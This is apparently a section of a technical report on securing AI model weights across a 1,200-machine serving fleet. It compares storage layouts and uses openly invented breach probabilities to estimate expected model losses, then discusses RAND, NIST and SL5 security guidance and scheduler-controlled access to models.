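On an open share, every machine mounts one filesystem that contains all 12 models, and the server accepts whatever UID a machine sends. A confined share uses the same storage servers but lets each machine read only one model, through per-model exports on NFS or through filesets and keys on Lustre. With separate filesystems, each model has its own storage servers behind a firewall that admits only the 100 or so machines serving that model.

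In the object-store layout, a machine downloads a model's files instead of mounting a filesystem that holds them. It first proves its identity to a credential service, which gives it a credential that can read only that model's files for perhaps an hour.

| Layout | Models that root on one machine can read | Stores to guard | Loading speed | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open share | 12 | 1 | Any load can use the full speed of the storage | One access rule |
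| Confined share | 1 | 1 | Almost the same | 12 sets of rules or keys, with a change whenever a machine switches models |
| Separate filesystems | 1 | 12 | A load can use only its own model's servers | 12 systems to buy, update and monitor |
| Object store | 1, if machines delete old copies | 1, plus the credential service and any local copies | Often an extra copy to local disk | 12 roles and a credential service that has to stay up |

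The numbers in the second column hold only if the access rules work. On a confined share, a guessed file handle or a forged address could make the actual number higher.

Separate filesystems lose the most speed when demand is uneven. Suppose an operator's storage can deliver 240 GB/s in total. If the 100 machines for one model restart together, they read 100 TB, which takes about 7 minutes from a single shared system. If the same hardware is split into 12 systems of 20 GB/s each, the restart takes 83 minutes while the other 11 systems are mostly idle. Restarting the whole fleet takes 83 minutes with either layout. A confined share avoids this problem, and in the Uppsala tests nodemap itself had almost no effect on speed.

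Object storage is already common in AI data centres. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes it as the backbone of their storage, with fast parallel reads at relatively low cost. It protects weights better because access depends on a credential and not on a UID, so an intruder with root gains nothing by switching users, but can still use the machine's own credential.

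The weakness of this layout is local copies. Serving engines usually expect files in a directory, so a machine often downloads the model to its own disk first. These copies remain after the credential expires, so a machine that has served five models without deleting any still has all five on its disk.

### The chance that an intruder gets in somewhere

Let p be the chance that an intruder gains root on a particular machine within a year. That machine escapes with probability 1 − p. If a break-in on one machine has no bearing on the others, all n machines escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that an intruder gains root on at least one is therefore:

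```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

The calculations below use a p of 0.1% a year, an invented number. Companies don't generally publish how often intruders gain root on their serving machines, and the real figure could be much higher or lower.

For 1,200 machines, the formula gives a 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%, chance that at least one is compromised in a year. On the open share, one compromised machine exposes all 12 models, so the expected loss is 12 × 0.70, or about 8.4 models a year. This is an average, since in any given year the fleet exposes either all 12 models or none.

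If each machine can read only one model, an intruder who wants a particular model must compromise one of the 100 machines that serve it. The chance of losing any given model is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, and the expected loss falls to about 1.1 models. But the chance of losing at least one model is still about 70%, because compromising any of the 1,200 machines exposes a model.

The benefit depends heavily on p:

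| Chance per machine per year | Chance of losing at least one model, either way | Expected loss on the open share | Expected loss with one model per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 11% | 1.4 | 0.12 |
| 0.1% | 70% | 8.4 | 1.1 |
| 1% | Over 99.9% | 12.0 | 7.6 |

Separation works best on machines that are already hard to break into, cutting the expected loss by a factor of 11 in the top row but only 1.6 in the bottom one. The bottom row also roughly matches ten years at 0.1%, so an operator that separated its models but improved nothing else would expect to lose more than half of them in a decade.

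Counting models ignores that some are more valuable than others. A model's chance of exposure depends on how many machines are allowed to read it. Suppose 20 of the machines are testing an unreleased model. If only those 20 can read it, its chance of exposure is about 2% a year. On the open share it is 70%, the same as for every other model. Companies tend to want to protect unreleased models most, and these models gain the most from separation because so few machines need them.

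### Flaws that every machine has in common

The formula assumes that break-ins are independent, but in a real fleet they wouldn't be. The 1,200 machines probably run the same operating system, GPU driver and container software. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) point out in *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* that a supercomputer may contain identical machines, so scanning one of them for flaws may be enough. This uniformity also helps an attacker, because a method that works on one machine is likely to work on the rest.

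The research organisation RAND (2024) says in its report on protecting model weights that flaws in widely used software are hard to find, but an attacker who has paid to find one can reuse it at little extra cost. RAND cites an earlier study in which a median of five years passed between an exploit developer finding such a flaw and an outsider finding it.

Suppose that, on top of the independent risk, there is a 5% chance each year that one flaw gives an intruder root on the whole fleet. This number is invented too.

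| Outcome in one year | Independent break-ins only | With the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Open share: all 12 models exposed | 70% | 71% |
| One model per machine: expected loss | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| One model per machine: all 12 exposed | Less than one in a trillion | 5% |

As the bottom row shows, the independence assumption makes the loss of every model look practically impossible, even though a single serious driver flaw could cause it. Separation on the storage server can't prevent this loss, because an intruder with root on the whole fleet controls machines that serve each of the 12 models.

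Dependence between machines can also make the formula overestimate the risk. If all of the 0.1% came from a flaw that hit every machine or none, the chance of losing anything would be 0.1% a year instead of 70%. The real figure is between the two and depends on how much of the risk the machines share.

The best argument for separate filesystems is the risk of a flaw in the storage server. On a confined share, an intruder with root on one serving machine can attack the server that holds all 12 models. If that server has an exploitable flaw in one year out of ten, the expected loss rises from 1.1 to 1.9 models. With separate filesystems it would stay at 1.1, because the firewall lets the intruder reach only the server for a model that the machine can already read.

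### Few copies and many readers

RAND advises AI companies to keep all copies of their weights on a small number of monitored systems with restricted access. Even if a company protects most of its copies well, an attacker can steal the weights from a less secure one.

A share stores each model once and gives the operator one system to watch, which appears to follow this advice. But every machine that mounts the share can make another copy, and anyone with root on that machine can choose where the copy goes. On the open share, each of 1,200 machines can read 12 models, which makes 14,400 pairs of a machine and a model it can read, compared with 1,200 on the confined share. Both layouts keep the same 12 copies, so an operator who counts only copies would rate them equally safe.

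The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted on the low tens, while others thought such a limit unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND thinks restricted interfaces could ease much of this disagreement, since most uses of a model don't require flexible read access to the full weights. A mounted share provides that kind of access, because any program with read permission can copy a whole file. It also increases the number of people with access, since engineers with root on a serving machine have it too.

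Keeping few copies is still sound advice, but each copy should also have as few readers as the work allows.

Copying a model to local disks lets the operator withdraw access to the share after the download, so the share has fewer readers at any moment, but it also creates up to 1,200 copies that are harder to monitor. The local copy adds little risk on a machine that serves the same model for months, but old copies can accumulate on a machine that changes models every day.

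### Weight enclaves in the SL5 draft

Level 5 (SL5) of RAND's five security levels describes a system that could plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators, wants to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the task force's first draft, proposes "weight enclaves" for the most sensitive models.

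A weight enclave is an isolated part of a network that has no connection to the outside world. It contains the protected models and every system that reads their weights directly, whether for training, fine-tuning or answering requests. Several rules apply to it:

- Each enclave stays within one building or site. Enclaves may not connect directly to each other over a network, and large transfers between them travel on encrypted physical media.
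- Only software that the company has tested and signed may run there. Nobody may write and run code interactively.
- Hardware limits outgoing traffic to a rate at which the weights couldn't leave within a useful time.
- The AI chips decrypt protected data internally and refuse the host machine access to it.

The last rule, a form of confidential computing, would change the comparison of layouts most, because a root user on a serving machine could no longer read any model. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current chips do not meet this rule. On NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, for example, memory isolation depends on a protected area of the main processor rather than on the GPU itself.

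These rules separate the enclave from the rest of the company's network, but not the models inside it from one another. If the invented fleet put all 12 models in one enclave with an open share, an intruder with root on one machine could still read all 12, although running hostile code there and getting the files out would be much harder. To also limit how many models an intruder could steal, the operator would need a confined share inside the enclave or a separate enclave for each model.

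The design doesn't suit a public service as it stands. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it mainly for a company whose models do AI research internally, and their network has no publicly accessible components. The traffic limit also depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that have to leave the network, which may not hold for a large public fleet. RAND had left the same gap, since its Level 5 calls for completely isolated storage "except for production use", with more research needed on models in production.

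A public fleet could still adopt some of these rules. Serving machines rarely need interactive coding tools, and a strict list of approved software would make it harder for an intruder to do much after getting in. A company could also reserve enclaves for unreleased models and keep those models off the public fleet's shared filesystem.

### What NIST asks of data storage

NIST's security guidance for supercomputers, SP 800-234 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), protects the storage servers better than it protects the files from machines that mount them. The final version, published in May 2026, builds on NIST's "moderate" set of security controls and adapts 60 of them.

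In their 2025 draft, only administrators may log in to the storage servers. Everyone else reaches data through services such as a mounted filesystem, and needs no further authorisation once in the system. This is reasonable on a research computer whose users don't have root. On a serving fleet, however, a thief would use the mount, and restricting logins to the storage servers doesn't prevent that.

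Two other parts of the 2025 draft fit model weights poorly:

- Logging on storage and computing machines has a lower priority than logging on management and login machines, because supercomputers produce so many records. For weights, the storage records may be the only sign that a machine read the wrong model.
- Operators may leave internal traffic unencrypted where encryption is impractical, and rely on a private network instead. An intruder on a serving machine is already inside that network.

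Guo and colleagues say in the draft that multi-tenant systems may need their own guidance. A fleet that isolates its models from one another is in practice a multi-tenant system, even if one company owns everything.

The newer draft, SP 800-239, deals with AI data centres directly. Guo and Tomlinson list model theft, container breakouts, malicious insiders and leaks between tenants among the threats. They want operators to define separate security requirements for raw data, intermediate data and models. Their suggestions include recording who accesses each model and watching for unusual patterns. None specifically addresses how a company should store weights or which machines should be able to read them.

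The most relevant suggestion is "zero trust", in which the system keeps checking the identity and rights of every user, device and program instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. In the 2025 supercomputer draft, by contrast, one successful entry was enough to reach the storage. The newer approach is better for weights.

Guo and Tomlinson overstate what zero trust can do, though, when they write that it prevents an attacker from stealing the model "even if one component is compromised". If the compromised component is a serving machine, its requests for its own model are legitimate and will pass every check. Zero trust could keep that machine from reading the other 11 models, as the confined share does.

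NIST published the draft of SP 800-239 on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. No later version seems to have appeared. The law firm Wiley notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the guidance is voluntary for private companies, but that NIST documents often end up in government contracts. More detailed standards may follow. The agenda for NIST's (2026) workshop on data centre security lists talks on the SL5 work, a RAND standard for Level 3 and a framework from NIST's own AI centre.

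The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that the most widely used security standards don't suit AI training because they are based on assumptions about ordinary data centres. It recommends starting from NIST's "high-impact" controls instead of the moderate set, and treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system, since a checkpoint is a portable copy of the model as well as a backup. Its analysis covers training, but a share full of finished weights deserves at least as much protection.

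### Machines that have to switch models

Operators have a good practical objection to limiting which models each machine can read. Demand shifts between models during the day, machines fail, and new models arrive. If any machine can read any model, a scheduler can put spare capacity wherever users need it. With fixed groups of 100 machines, the service might turn away users of one model while machines in another group stand idle. Since GPUs cost far more than most storage, even a little idle time could cost more than a simpler access system saves.

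There is a middle ground between one model per machine and all 12. If each machine may read k models, and the operator spreads them evenly, then 100 × k machines can read each model. With p at the invented 0.1%:

| Models each machine may read | Machines that can read each model | Yearly chance of exposure for each model | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9.5% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 200 | 18% | 2.2 |
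| 3 | 300 | 26% | 3.1 |
| 6 | 600 | 45% | 5.4 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 70% | 8.4 |

Another option is to keep 60 machines, 5% of the fleet, as a pool that can serve any model, and to give each of the others one model. This small amount of flexibility adds fairly little exposure. Each model has 155 possible readers, and the expected loss is 1.7. The pool machines are obvious targets, so they need the closest monitoring.

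A better answer is to separate what a machine may serve from what it can read right now. The system that places jobs already knows which model each machine is about to load, so it can arrange access at that moment:

1. The scheduler picks a machine for `model-07` and informs a separate access controller.
2. The machine stops its old serving engine, clears its GPU memory and deletes any local copy of the old model.
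3. The access controller removes the machine's right to read the old model and waits for the storage servers to confirm the change.
4. The controller grants access to `model-07`, and the machine loads it.
5. When loading has finished, the controller can withdraw access until the next start.

Supercomputers already restrict logins in a similar way. In the 2025 draft by Guo and colleagues, users can reach only the machines the scheduler has assigned to them. The delay should be small, since Cambridge-1 could move a machine into another nodemap within seconds. An object store can do the same by issuing the credential only once the scheduler has placed the job.

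Clearing GPU memory in step 2 is easy to overlook. Guo and Tomlinson warn that whoever uses a GPU next may be able to read data left in its memory. In a serving fleet, an intruder could get the previous model this way, as well as the current one.

Even if a machine gets access to a model only when the scheduler places it there, an intruder who stays on the machine can collect every model it receives. If the machine changes models weekly, a month's stay could yield about five. The intruder could also ignore the instruction to delete old copies. Restarting the machine from a clean system image before each switch would remove most intruders but lengthen the interruption. The operator should trigger that restart from outside the machine.

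The scheduler and the access controller also become very attractive targets, since whoever controls them can open all 12 models. Serving machines must not be able to request models for themselves, or an attacker with root on one machine could request each model in turn. People can't approve every placement, but they can approve the list of models that each group of machines may ever serve. The controller would refuse any placement outside that list, even if the request came from the scheduler. An unreleased model might be approved for 20 machines, and adding another could require approval from two people.

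If the access controller fails, machines can't switch models or restart normally, but the ones already running can continue because their weights are in GPU memory, so an outage is inconvenient rather than immediately serious. Operators may still be tempted to give every machine temporary access to everything. It would be safer to plan a narrower emergency rule in advance, such as letting each machine reload only the model it served last.
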